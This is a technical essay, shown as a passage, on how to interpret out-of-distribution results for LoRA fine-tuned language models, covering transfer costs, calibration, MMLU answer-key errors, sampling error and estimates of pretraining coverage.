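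The comparison requires both models to answer the same questions. Yang and colleagues write that they used the public validation split of every benchmark as the test set, but they don't repeat this statement for the shift experiment. Their figures support the use of the same splits there. After they removed questions that didn't have four options, the validation splits had 295 questions for ARC-Challenge and 567 for ARC-Easy. Every ARC accuracy they report for the two Laplace methods in the shift tables matches a whole number of correct answers out of these totals. For example, 204 out of 295 is 69.2%, and 445 out of 567 is 78.5%.

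With so few questions, the ARC-Challenge transfer cost of −1.6 has a standard error of almost four points, so the true value could easily be zero. The ARC-Easy transfer cost of 7.0 is about three standard errors above zero. Both standard errors are probably too large, because they treat the two scores as independent even though the models answered the same questions.

Unequal training sets are a more serious concern. Each run used batches of four, so 5,000 steps was about 4 passes through OpenBookQA's 4,957 training questions, 9 through ARC-Easy's 2,251 and 18 through ARC-Challenge's 1,119. The model fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge therefore saw fewer distinct questions and had more opportunity to memorize them. It might have scored higher with as many training questions as OpenBookQA has, which would make the difficulty gap smaller and the drop in score from transfer larger. Calderon and colleagues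 avoided this problem by using the same amount of labelled data for every dataset within a task.

Training set size can't explain why the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA scored lower on ARC-Easy than the model fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, which had less than half as much training data. The way the questions were selected may explain it. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge exclude questions that simple programs could answer by text search or word association, while ARC-Easy consists of such questions. A model fine-tuned on ARC-Easy may learn to use word associations that training on OpenBookQA discourages. This would also explain why fine-tuning on OpenBookQA instead of ARC-Challenge lowers accuracy only slightly on ARC-Challenge.

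However, Qwen2.5-7B lost no measurable accuracy on ARC-Easy when it was fine-tuned on a different dataset. It scored almost 96% with either fine-tuning set, so target-specific training could add little. Its pretraining text may also have included the ARC questions. The accuracy lost in transfer therefore depends on the model as well as the two datasets, and a near or far label based on Llama-2-7B may not hold for Qwen2.5-7B.

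### MMLU has no matching training set

Researchers can't calculate A(T, T) for an MMLU subject in the same way. MMLU offers five worked examples per subject and an average of 27 development questions, far too few for comparable fine-tuning. The most practical substitute is the score of the base model before fine-tuning, A(0, T). It gives another exact split of the total drop:

A(S, S) − A(S, T) = [A(0, S) − A(0, T)] + [gain on S − gain on T]

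Here, the gain on a dataset is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's. Suppose a base model scores 57% on OpenBookQA and 40% on law, and fine-tuning on OpenBookQA changes these scores to 79% and 37%. The table in a typical paper would show a drop of 42 points from OpenBookQA to law. Of those points, 17 were already present in the base model, 22 come from the gain on OpenBookQA, and only 3 come from the loss on law.

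If the base model hasn't learned to reply with a letter, its score will be low for reasons unrelated to law, and fine-tuning will appear to improve its legal knowledge. Putting a few OpenBookQA questions and answers in the prompt teaches the format without changing any weights. The control still can't completely isolate difficulty, since a low score on law could mean either that the questions are hard or that the base model saw little legal text in pretraining.

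The published shift tables don't include this control. In a related experiment, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and chatbot responses, and measured how much its scores fell on six general benchmarks, including MMLU. The average drop was 1.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.3 with their own method, BaRA. These averages combine very different tasks, and the fine-tuning data was different, so they can't serve as a control for chemistry or physics scores after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA. Jo's tests on 15 MMLU topics are closer to the missing control because they compare the same small model before and after fine-tuning, but his fine-tuning data came from opinion polls and a game show.

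Researchers can run a smaller version of the transfer test with MMLU's worked examples. They can put five law examples in the base model's prompt, then replace them with five from OpenBookQA, and compare the two scores on the law questions. Calderon and colleagues ran such tests with examples from matching and mismatched datasets. The source of the examples affected accuracy, but less than the source of the fine-tuning data did. A small effect from mismatched examples therefore doesn't guarantee a small drop in accuracy after thousands of training steps on mismatched data.

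### Difficulty of individual questions

Average scores don't show which questions cause a drop. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, studied this with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For each test image, they averaged the class probabilities p of several networks and calculated the entropy:

s = −Σ_j p_j · log p_j

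They repeated this throughout training and took the mean, which they call the confusion score. It is low when the networks confidently agree on one class and high when the probability is spread over several. The calculation doesn't require the correct label.

| Test set | Mean confusion score | Accuracy after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% |
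| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% |

The three shifted sets have the same classes as CIFAR-10 but a larger share of confusing images. Şimşek and colleagues traced most of the lost accuracy to those images. The mean score is only a rough guide to accuracy, since CIFAR-10.2 has a slightly lower score than CIFAR-10.1 but also lower accuracy.

A similar analysis of exam questions would separate a change in the mix of questions from a change in how well the model handles each kind. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. If the source is 80% easy and the target is 30% easy, the model will score 82% on the source and 62% on the target, even though its ability hasn't changed. If it gets only 40% of the target's hard questions right, its target score falls to 55%. The change in mix then accounts for 20 points of the 27-point drop, and the other 7 come from doing worse on questions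 of the same difficulty.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a rise in a model's loss into three parts. The first comes from a greater share of harder examples of a kind that was frequent in training, which in an MMLU slice might be science questions with more steps. The second comes from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which might mean that some word associations stop being useful. The third comes from poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training, which might be questions on contract law. The paper tests its method on tabular and image data, so applying it to language models would first require a good way to decide which exam questions count as familiar.

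Confusion scores can count distribution shift as difficulty. The networks learned from the source data, so an image may confuse them because it is unlike that data. For MMLU, it would be safer to take difficulty scores from base models, or from models fine-tuned on several unrelated datasets. A researcher could then compare law questions with OpenBookQA questions that have the same difficulty scores.

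### Confidence on harder questions

ECE can also rise because questions are harder. If a model's accuracy falls for any reason while its confidence stays the same, it becomes more overconfident. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much confidence changed. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. Overconfidence in every bin is a reasonable assumption for standard fine-tuning at 5,000 steps, where ECE was high on every dataset in the shift experiment. The table uses this assumption to estimate average confidence from the results of Yang and colleagues.

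| Test set | Estimated average confidence | Fall in confidence from OpenBookQA | Fall in accuracy from OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 94.8 | – | – |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.1 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 93.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Computer science | 76.2 | 18.6 | 36.7 |
| Engineering | 79.6 | 15.2 | 37.5 |
| Law | 72.6 | 22.2 | 41.3 |
| Health | 82.5 | 12.3 | 30.4 |

The model's confidence fell on MMLU, but only by about 40% to 54% as much as its accuracy. On law, accuracy fell by 41.3 points and confidence by 22.2, and the difference of 19.1 points equals the rise in ECE. If confidence had stayed at 94.8%, ECE on law would have been 57.4 instead of 35.2. If the model was underconfident in some bins, its true average confidence was lower than the table shows.

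On ARC-Challenge, the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA was better calibrated than the one fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself, with an ECE of 22.2 against 31.0. Eighteen passes through a small training set probably made the ARC-Challenge model overconfident. On ARC-Easy, the OpenBookQA model was slightly worse calibrated than the one fine-tuned on that dataset, with an ECE of 15.8 against 13.4.

Applying Laplace-LoRA removed most of this overconfidence and reversed the result on ARC-Challenge, where ECE was 7.4 for the model fine-tuned on the target and 8.8 for the shifted one. On ARC-Easy, ECE was 5.4 and 6.2, respectively. So the shift made calibration slightly worse once both models had the same correction. With standard LoRA, differences in overfitting can easily be larger than the effect of the shift.

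The MMLU results also lack a comparison with the base model, whose ECE on law is unknown. If that ECE was already 25, fine-tuning on OpenBookQA added about 10 points, but if it was 5, fine-tuning added 30.

### Errors in the answer key

Some MMLU questions look hard because the benchmark marks correct answers as wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked a sample of questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. The errors include wrong answers in the key, unclear wording, and questions with no correct option or more than one.

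Virology is one of the seven subjects in Yang and colleagues' health group. If the subjects were equal in size, virology's errors alone would affect about 8% of the group's questions. That share is far too small to explain the 30-point drop in accuracy on health, but it is larger than most differences between methods. Researchers can drop virology or score models on MMLU-Redux, the corrected version of MMLU that Gema and colleagues released.

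Errors in the answer key affect calibration too. If a model is 95% confident and is right 95% of the time, but one in ten answers in a slice's key is wrong, its measured accuracy will be about 86%, and it will seem overconfident by 9 points. A method that lowered the model's confidence to 86% would get a better ECE on this slice, although the original confidence was correct.

A faulty test key lowers A(T, T) and A(S, T) alike, so its effect mostly counts as difficulty in the split between difficulty and transfer. It also lowers the base model's score, so the gain or loss from fine-tuning remains fairly reliable. This is another reason to prefer those comparisons to the total drop.

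Confusion scores might help find more errors. Şimşek and colleagues looked at images that had low confusion scores but that the networks still got wrong. Some of these images had the wrong label. In the others, the networks agreed on the wrong class because of a misleading background, such as the sea behind a plane. Similarly, if several strong models confidently agree on an MMLU answer that differs from the key, it is worth having an expert check the question, but their agreement alone doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

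### The sampling error of a small slice

A small slice gives only a rough estimate of accuracy, even if its answer key has no errors. College chemistry and college physics have roughly 100 questions each. At a true accuracy of 40%, the standard error is 4.9 points, so about 95% of such slices would give a score between 30% and 50%. Samplawski and colleagues report Llama-2-7B chemistry scores for eight methods, ranging from 36.0% to 44.1%. If the best and worst methods had answered separate sets of 100 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 6.9 points, so even this 8.1-point gap could be due to chance.

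Larger slices give more precise scores. The health group, with seven subjects, has at least 700 questions and a standard error below two points. The law group, with three subjects, has at least 300 questions and a standard error below three points. Moving the far test from the original groups to chemistry and physics made it less precise.

Duan and colleagues compared ten methods on the same two subjects with Qwen2.5-7B and report gains of 3–7% for BaRA over competing Bayesian methods. BaRA scored 55.73% on chemistry and 54.17% on physics. It led Laplace-LoRA by 7.0 and 3.4 points, which matches the reported range, but it led BLoB, the strongest Bayesian competitor, by only 1.04 and 0.52 points. If each run had 96 questions, as BLoB's chemistry score suggests, the leads over BLoB amount to one question and half a question per run, and one method would score highest even if all ten were equally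 good.

The spread that these papers print beside each score covers only the variation between training runs with different random seeds. For an average over K runs, the full standard error is roughly:

√(p(1−p)/n + σ²/K)

Here n is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation between runs. For standard LoRA on chemistry, Samplawski and colleagues report an accuracy of 53.0% and a σ of 1.3 over eight runs. The runs contribute an error of about 0.5 points and the questions about 5.0, so the total is about 5.0 and would barely change with 80 runs instead of eight.

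A claim about robustness to college chemistry, or to large shifts in general, extends to questions outside the slice, so it has to account for sampling error. The spread over seeds is enough if the aim is only to find out which method does best on these 100 questions.

Paired tests make better use of a small slice. Two methods that answer the same questions will usually agree on most of them, and those questions reveal nothing about which method is better. Let b be the number of questions that only the first method gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are:

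difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose two methods score 45% and 40% on the same 100 questions, with 8 questions that only the first answers correctly (b = 8) and 3 that only the second does (c = 3). The paired standard error of the difference is 3.3 points, compared with 7.0 if each method had answered a separate set of 100 questions. The five-point difference still isn't convincing, because two equally good methods would split 11 disagreements at least this unevenly about 23% of the time. They would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 only about 1% of the time.

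This test requires the answers to individual questions, which none of these papers includes. Even with pairing, very small differences are hard to detect. If two methods disagree on 11% of questions, a researcher needs about 4,400 questions to reduce the standard error to half a point, the precision needed to distinguish a one-point lead from chance.

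## Out of which distribution: fine-tuning data or pretraining data

How far a slice is out-of-distribution depends on which training data it is compared with. More questions would make the score on the slice more precise, but they wouldn't settle that choice. Yang and colleagues called MMLU law a larger shift compared with OpenBookQA's elementary science questions. But Llama-2-7B had also learned from a huge pretraining corpus that very likely contained a good deal of legal text, so law may not be far from that corpus.

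### The argument in four steps

1. Researchers call a slice far because it differs from the fine-tuning set.
2. The model's answers also depend on what it learned in pretraining.
3. The pretraining text may have covered the slice's subject thoroughly.
4. So a high score on a far slice need not show that the model can handle unfamiliar material, and a low score need not come from unfamiliarity.

Recent papers take the fine-tuning set as their reference distribution. Balabanov and Linander (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, call MMLU "out-of-domain" because they fine-tuned on a different dataset. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses "in-distribution" for data that resembles the post-training set.

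Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give evidence in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* that answers depend on pretraining. They fine-tuned 18 models with LoRA on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. They then replaced LoRA's correction with its average over many inputs, so that every question received the same correction. This kept 85% of the gain in accuracy. They also trained one constant vector per layer directly, which reached a mean accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% without fine-tuning. These vectors are the same for every question, so the differences between answers to different questions had to come from the frozen pretrained model.

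Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. On science questions, fine-tuned checkpoints did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining reached 105 billion tokens. Fine-tuning does more than add a constant shift, since LoRA kept 61% of its gain when they removed the constant part. But all these tests evaluated each adapter on the task it was trained on. Pretraining presumably matters even more for law, since OpenBookQA covers almost none of it.

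Distance from the fine-tuning set also doesn't explain some differences between models. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned several models on 128 examples from SNLI, a sentence-pair dataset. OPT 30B scored 76.8% on SciTail, which is based on science questions, but 49.7% on PAWS, a paraphrase dataset where guessing gives 50%. OLMo2 32B did better on PAWS (69.6%) than on SciTail (60.7%). Both models had the same fine-tuning and test data, so the reversal must have another cause. Different pretraining is an obvious candidate, though the models also differ in design.

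The least certain step is determining how much pretraining covered. *Contextures* (2025) argues that pretraining sets are so large that test samples missing from them are very unlikely. That is plausible for topics such as contract law, but much less so for individual questions. *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (2025) points out that outsiders don't know exactly which data most open-weight models were trained on, so they can't guarantee that a test set is new to a model.

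*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on AI-written stories that should contain no typos, then adding typos to the test stories. Nobody can do the equivalent with MMLU law and Llama-2-7B. The four steps therefore show only that we can't tell from the "far" label whether law is familiar to that model.

### Naming the reference

Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the move to fine-tuning large base models "calls for a revisiting of the definition of 'in-distribution'". Their likelihood ratio keeps the fine-tuning data as the reference and uses the base model to represent human language in general.

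Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose a definition with a separate reference for each stage of training. (This is not the team behind BLoB.) An input x is OOD for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if

p_k(x) < τ_k

where τ_k is a threshold for that stage. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format. Pretraining covered the code, but instruction tuning never covered the format, so a wrong reply is a failure to follow instructions and not a lack of knowledge. They call for benchmarks that label each input with the distribution it departs from.

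An earlier survey, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), similarly records where a shift occurs, which may be between pretraining and fine-tuning data or at several points at once. When researchers fine-tune a model on OpenBookQA and test it on law questions, they usually specify only the shift between the fine-tuning and test data.

### Four combinations of distance and coverage

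Suppose a researcher has fine-tuned a model on OpenBookQA. Its test questions could fall into any of these cells:

| | Well covered by pretraining | Poorly covered by pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the fine-tuning set** | Why does a metal spoon get hot in soup? | What does a beetle that biologists discovered last month eat? |
| **Far from the fine-tuning set** | What makes a contract binding under US law? | Who may fish in a village pond, under by-laws that the village never published? |

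The model should get the spoon question right. We learn little from a correct answer, because the model could have learned it during pretraining or fine-tuning. If the model misses many such questions, fine-tuning probably caused the errors, for example through overfitting.

A correct answer on contracts suggests that fine-tuning left the model's legal knowledge usable, but it doesn't show that the model can reason about an unfamiliar field. A wrong answer could mean that fine-tuning did damage or that the question is hard, and the base model's score would help distinguish the two.

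A correct answer to the beetle question would mean that the model inferred it from related species or made a lucky guess. A wrong answer would probably mean that the model didn't know the fact, even though the question looks just like the fine-tuning data.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MMLU questions and tested it on held-out ones, so the test questions were near the fine-tuning data by design. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model, after a few worked examples, gave the correct answer a low probability. In one version of the fine-tuning set, the answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards equal probabilities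 for all four letters, while the model trained on the second moved towards half B and half C.

So when the model couldn't answer a question, it gave the answers that fine-tuning had paired with other questions it couldn't answer. However, this measure doesn't distinguish a topic missing from pretraining from a hard question on a familiar topic.

The model can only guess at the village's fishing rules. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out more generally that adjusting a model's weights cannot supply information that is absent from the data used for the adjustment. A fair test would put the by-laws in the prompt and ask the model to apply them. If the model succeeded, that would be the best evidence in the table for generalization to unfamiliar material. A failure would still be ambiguous, because fine-tuning might have weakened the model's ability to follow written rules.

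### Questions about the adapter

The "far" label is still sound for Yang and colleagues' purpose, which was to test whether fine-tuning on school science makes a model overconfident about other subjects and whether Laplace-LoRA helps. The fine-tuning set is the right reference for both questions, however much legal text the pretraining data contained. Laplace-LoRA's uncertainty covers only the LoRA weights, and the only data that constrain those weights are OpenBookQA questions.

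Balabanov and Linander explicitly take the same view, treating the pretrained weights as prior knowledge and setting aside where that knowledge came from. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) also focuses on the adapter when it tests whether a model fine-tuned for a financial task keeps its general abilities.

Good pretraining coverage makes a slice more useful for detecting forgetting, because fine-tuning can only damage knowledge the model already had. Llama-2-7B scored little better than chance on college physics, so that slice could have revealed hardly any loss of knowledge. A subject the base model knows well would be a better test of forgetting but a worse test of performance on unfamiliar material.

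| Claim about a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA | If law is only known to be far from OpenBookQA | If pretraining also barely covered law |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning spared or damaged what the model knew about law | Testable, with scores from before fine-tuning | Hard to test, with little knowledge to lose |
| One method is better calibrated than another on law | Holds | Holds, and is evidence about a subject new to the model |
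| Skills learned from OpenBookQA carry over to law | Needs a comparison with the base model | Needs the same comparison |
| The model can handle unfamiliar subjects | Does not follow from a good score | Gains support from a good score, if guessing can't explain it |
| Unfamiliarity caused a low score | Does not follow | Possible, once difficulty is ruled out |

Most of the calibration results in the Laplace-LoRA line of papers belong in the second row, and the argument does not invalidate them. But it is a mistake to read "robust under large distribution shift" as a claim about the fourth row.

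### What Mistral 7B kept and what it lost

Balabanov and Linander studied the adapter's effects in more detail by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, on the 9,741 training questions of CommonsenseQA. These questions ask about everyday matters, such as where a revolving door also serves as a security measure (a bank). They trained up to 20 separate LoRA adapters for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and averaged the resulting predictions. They tested on 1,221 held-out CommonsenseQA questions, 3,153 MMLU questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and 3,077 MMLU questions in social sciences. At these sizes, accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point.

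The models began to overfit after about two epochs, but accuracy barely fell. On the charts, it stays at roughly 80–84% for CommonsenseQA, 47–49% for STEM and 66–70% for social sciences. ECE rose as training continued, which means the models lost some of their ability to judge when they were wrong. Learning the answer format can't explain much of this pattern, since Mistral 7B almost always replied with a letter even before fine-tuning.

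To see where the confidence came from, Balabanov and Linander used two measures. Predictive entropy is high when the averaged prediction is spread over several options. Mutual information measures how far the separately fine-tuned models disagree:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of each model's prediction

Suppose two models both give A and B a probability of one half. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and mutual information is zero because the two predictions are identical. If one model instead gives A a probability of one and the other gives B a probability of one, the average prediction is the same, but mutual information rises to 0.69. Balabanov and Linander call the first case "known-uncertain" and the second "unknown".

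Many of the wrong answers on STEM were known-uncertain at the third epoch, when the loss on CommonsenseQA was lowest, and a large share were still known-uncertain at the tenth, well into overfitting. The models had kept a shared uncertainty that probably came from Mistral 7B. On social sciences, entropy fell markedly during training, and the confusing questions moved more quickly into the unknown group. Fine-tuning had replaced the original uncertainty with confident answers that sometimes conflicted.

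Balabanov and Linander suggest that social science questions resemble CommonsenseQA, which would explain why fine-tuning changed the model more on them. But it is doubtful that the STEM questions should be called "known", because all the adapters use the same pretrained weights and so share any gap in Mistral 7B's knowledge. If pretraining never covered a subject, every model could make the same vague prediction on a question about it, and mutual information would be near zero. Mutual information measures what the fine-tuning data left undetermined, so it can miss that a question is unfamiliar relative to the pretraining data.

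### Does the model fall back on pretraining?

In an online post, *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, Riché suggests that when a far input lies outside the fine-tuning distribution but inside the pretraining distribution, the model drops the behaviors it learned in fine-tuning and returns to those from pretraining. He presents this as speculation and cites no experiment for it.

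A layer adapted with LoRA computes W₀·a + B·A·a, so a complete fallback to the original layer would require B·A·a = 0. This would happen if law questions produced vectors a that the matrix A mapped to zero. If the conjecture were right, scores on contract law would be close to the base model's, and a good score would reveal very little about the fine-tuning.

The steady accuracy on MMLU and the lasting uncertainty on STEM fit the conjecture fairly well, but the calibration results don't. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, ECE on the MMLU groups was much higher after 5,000 steps than at the checkpoint chosen by validation. Both checkpoints came from the same base model, so a model that had fully returned to its pretrained behaviour would have had the same ECE both times.

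Zhang and colleagues give a more vivid counterexample. They asked MetaMath, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, whether the US has nuclear power plants. It answered that 30 of the 50 states have them, calculated that this is 60%, multiplied 60% by 50 and gave 30 as its final answer. The model still did calculations even though the question had nothing to do with mathematics. This single example was chosen by the researchers, so it doesn't show how often such spillover happens. The spillover is unsurprising, though, given the finding by Gröger and colleagues that LoRA pushes nearly all of a task's inputs in the same direction. They measured this push on inputs from the fine-tuning task, so we don't yet know whether it weakens on distant inputs.

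Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) give a rival account of what happens far from the training data in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that networks often drift towards a constant prediction, the one that would minimize training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this prediction is the overall frequency of each class. They saw the drift on eight datasets, mostly of images. They attributed it to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker internal signals, so that the network's built-in constants determined the output.

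For a model fine-tuned on data with correct answers spread evenly across the letters, the constant prediction would be 25% for each option. Llama-2-7B's estimated confidence fell on law questions, but only to about 73%. A direct test would compare the base and fine-tuned models' probabilities on each question. If Riché is right, the two sets of probabilities should become more similar as questions get further from the fine-tuning data. If the fine-tuned model is instead drifting towards a constant, its probabilities should approach 25% for each option.

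### Does interpolation over a vast corpus count as generalization?

Someone could accept that pretraining covered law and still argue that answering new law questions is generalization. Part of this disagreement is about the word "interpolation", which has at least three meanings in this debate.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes two of them. In the geometric sense, a prediction is interpolation if the input lies in the convex hull of the training points, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. By this standard, even ordinary test questions tend to be extrapolation. Suppose each of OpenBookQA's 4,957 training questions becomes a vector of 4,096 numbers. A new question lies outside the hull if any of its numbers is higher or lower than every training value in that position, which has a chance of 2/4,958 for each number. If the numbers were independent,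 the chance of at least one such case would be

1 − (1 − 2/4,958)^4,096 ≈ 0.81

So about four in five new OpenBookQA questions would count as extrapolation on this ground alone. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) quotes the conclusion that prediction in such models "always amounts to extrapolation". A definition that counts nearly everything as extrapolation can't distinguish ARC questions from law questions.

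The other sense comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who looks at whether an input lies between training examples on a latent manifold, a simpler surface where meaningful inputs fall within the high-dimensional space. A new contract dispute would then be interpolation for a model that had read many similar ones. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines interpolation much more strictly, as covering only token sequences that occurred in pretraining, so the same dispute in new wording would be extrapolation.

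The distinction hardly matters to many users. Someone who wants help with an ordinary contract needs a model that handles new cases similar to those people have already written about, and handling them well is generalization in the usual statistical sense. A claim that a model can handle subjects with no such literature needs more evidence, and studies with known training data suggest that success on such subjects depends on exactly what is new.

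In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025), a small transformer predicted mathematical functions that had zero probability in its training data, apparently because they were combinations of functions it had learned. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), small transformers learned to solve every task in a family once training covered about two thirds of the range. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested models that write programs. The models did as well as usual on programs with new behaviour and familiar syntax, but their success rate fell by more than 30% when the structure was new.

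Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, explain why good results on covered material can't settle the matter. They trained a transformer on strings such as "aabb", in which a run of a's is followed by the same number of b's. They gave it prompts such as "abaa", which break the ordering rule and so never occur in training. The model still made the numbers of a's and b's equal in 43.7% of its completions.

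Reizinger and colleagues gave two other models extra training on the forbidden prompts, helpful for one and harmful for the other. All three models had the same minimal loss on ordinary strings but differed widely on the forbidden prompts. No test on ordinary strings could have revealed that difference. An MMLU slice that pretraining covered well has the same limitation, even if its questions are nothing like the fine-tuning set.

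## Estimating what a hidden pretraining corpus covers

Meta has not published Llama-2-7B's pretraining text, so outsiders can't look up how much law or physics it contains. They can use the model's probabilities or similar, publicly searchable corpora to estimate pretraining coverage, meaning how much text in the pretraining corpus resembles a given target. These estimates predict fairly well which of two corpora will produce the better score on one benchmark, but they are much less reliable for ranking MMLU subjects, and labeling subjects as near or far relative to pretraining would require such a ranking.

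### Three proxies for coverage

Perplexity requires only the model. For a text u of N tokens, it is:

PPL(u) = exp[ −(1/N) · Σ log P(u_i | u_<i) ]

A model should predict text better if it was trained on more text like it, so low perplexity suggests good coverage. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity, its inverse, is 4. Perplexity was a poor guide to distance from a fine-tuning set, but here the reference distribution is the pretraining text itself.

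A second proxy counts how often a question's n-grams occur in an open corpus, such as Dolma, the collection of about 3 trillion tokens behind the OLMo models. If a question has m n-grams and c(g) is the number of times that n-gram g occurs in the corpus, the score is:

log-average count = log[ (1/m) · Σ c(g_i) ]

The score averages n-gram counts before taking the logarithm, so one stock phrase can dominate it. If nine of a question's ten n-grams never occur and the tenth occurs 10,000 times, the average is 1,000, the same as if all ten occurred 1,000 times. Using this score for Llama assumes that Llama's hidden corpus resembles the open one.

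Word-level cross-entropy compares the word frequencies of a whole benchmark with those of a corpus:

H(P_eval, P_pre) = −Σ_w P_eval(w) · log P_pre(w)

P_eval(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P_pre(w) is the same share in the corpus. Suppose half of a benchmark's words are "the" and half are "magnet". If their shares of the corpus are 1/16 and 1/1,024, then −log₂ P_pre(w) is 4 bits for "the" and 10 bits for "magnet", and the cross-entropy is the average, 7 bits. If "magnet" were four times rarer in the corpus, its value would rise to 12 bits and the cross-entropy to 8. A lower cross-entropy means a closer match. Word order has no effect, so shuffling the words of a physics textbook in the corpus would not change the result.

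### Word overlap and benchmark scores

Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, tested the third proxy on models whose pretraining text they knew. They pretrained models with about 400 million, 1.3 billion and 3.4 billion weights on samples of 8.5 to 60 billion tokens, then tested them on ten benchmarks without fine-tuning. Their main comparison used three collections of web text: FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages, DCLM, which is also heavily filtered, and the older C4. These are some of the results for the 1.3-billion model after 26 billion tokens, with cross-entropy first and accuracy second:

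| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 11.19, 65.9% | 11.55, 63.2% | 11.65, 54.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 11.54, 26.6% | 11.65, 22.6% | 11.74, 20.0% |
| MMLU | 11.36, 25.9% | 11.41, 25.0% | 11.52, 23.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues) | 11.20, 40.2% | 11.06, 40.8% | 11.04, 41.3% |

Each corpus contained about 99.9% of the words in each benchmark, so the presence or absence of words can't explain the scores. Word frequencies explained them much better. For the largest model, the order of the three corpora by cross-entropy matched their order by score on all ten benchmarks. The order reversed on HellaSwag, where C4 was the closest match and produced the best score, so the pattern isn't simply that FineWeb-Edu makes better models.

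With only three corpora, two rankings agree by chance one time in six. The ten benchmarks produced only three different rankings of the corpora, so they are not ten independent confirmations, but even three independent agreements would happen by chance only once in 216 times. Chung and Kim also trained the smallest model on five separate samples of each corpus. On ARC-Easy, the standard deviation between samples was at most 0.7 points, while the corpora differed by more than four points.

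The cause is less certain, because the corpora differ in more than word frequency. FineWeb-Edu probably contains more science explanations as well as more science words. The size of the differences also suggests that another factor is involved. On ARC-Easy, moving from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM raises cross-entropy by 0.36 and lowers the score by 2.7 points, while moving from DCLM to C4 raises cross-entropy by only 0.10 and lowers the score by 8.6 points. Chung and Kim propose adding synthetic sentences that contain rare benchmark words, which would better isolate the effect of frequency, but they did not run that experiment.

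They also argue that the absolute number of times a word appears during training matters. When they increased the FineWeb-Edu sample from 8.5 to 26 billion tokens, the smallest model's ARC-Easy score rose from 57.0% to 62.4%, while cross-entropy stayed at 11.19. But a longer training run can improve a model in many ways, so this result is weak evidence that word counts caused the gain.

The MMLU scores are weak evidence, and their ranking doesn't show that word overlap gave these models any knowledge of the subjects. All the scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and even the largest model scored only between 23.8% and 25.2%. The benchmark has enough questions to make a two-point difference larger than sampling error. But a model that can't answer the questions may still choose one letter more often than the others, and this will slightly raise or lower its score if the correct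 answers aren't spread evenly across the letters.

Some benchmarks didn't follow the pattern. On BLiMP, a grammar test, DCLM had the lowest cross-entropy but scored 61.0%, compared with about 80% for the other two corpora. In tests on other languages, cross-entropy showed no consistent relation to performance.

### Comparing subjects instead of corpora

Chung and Kim warn against using cross-entropy to compare different benchmarks. With FineWeb-Edu, ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy had cross-entropies of 11.08 and 11.19, but the largest model scored 38.8% on the first and 73.7% on the second. Difficulty is one reason. Another is visible when cross-entropy is split into two parts:

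H(P_eval, P_pre) = H(P_eval) + KL(P_eval ‖ P_pre)

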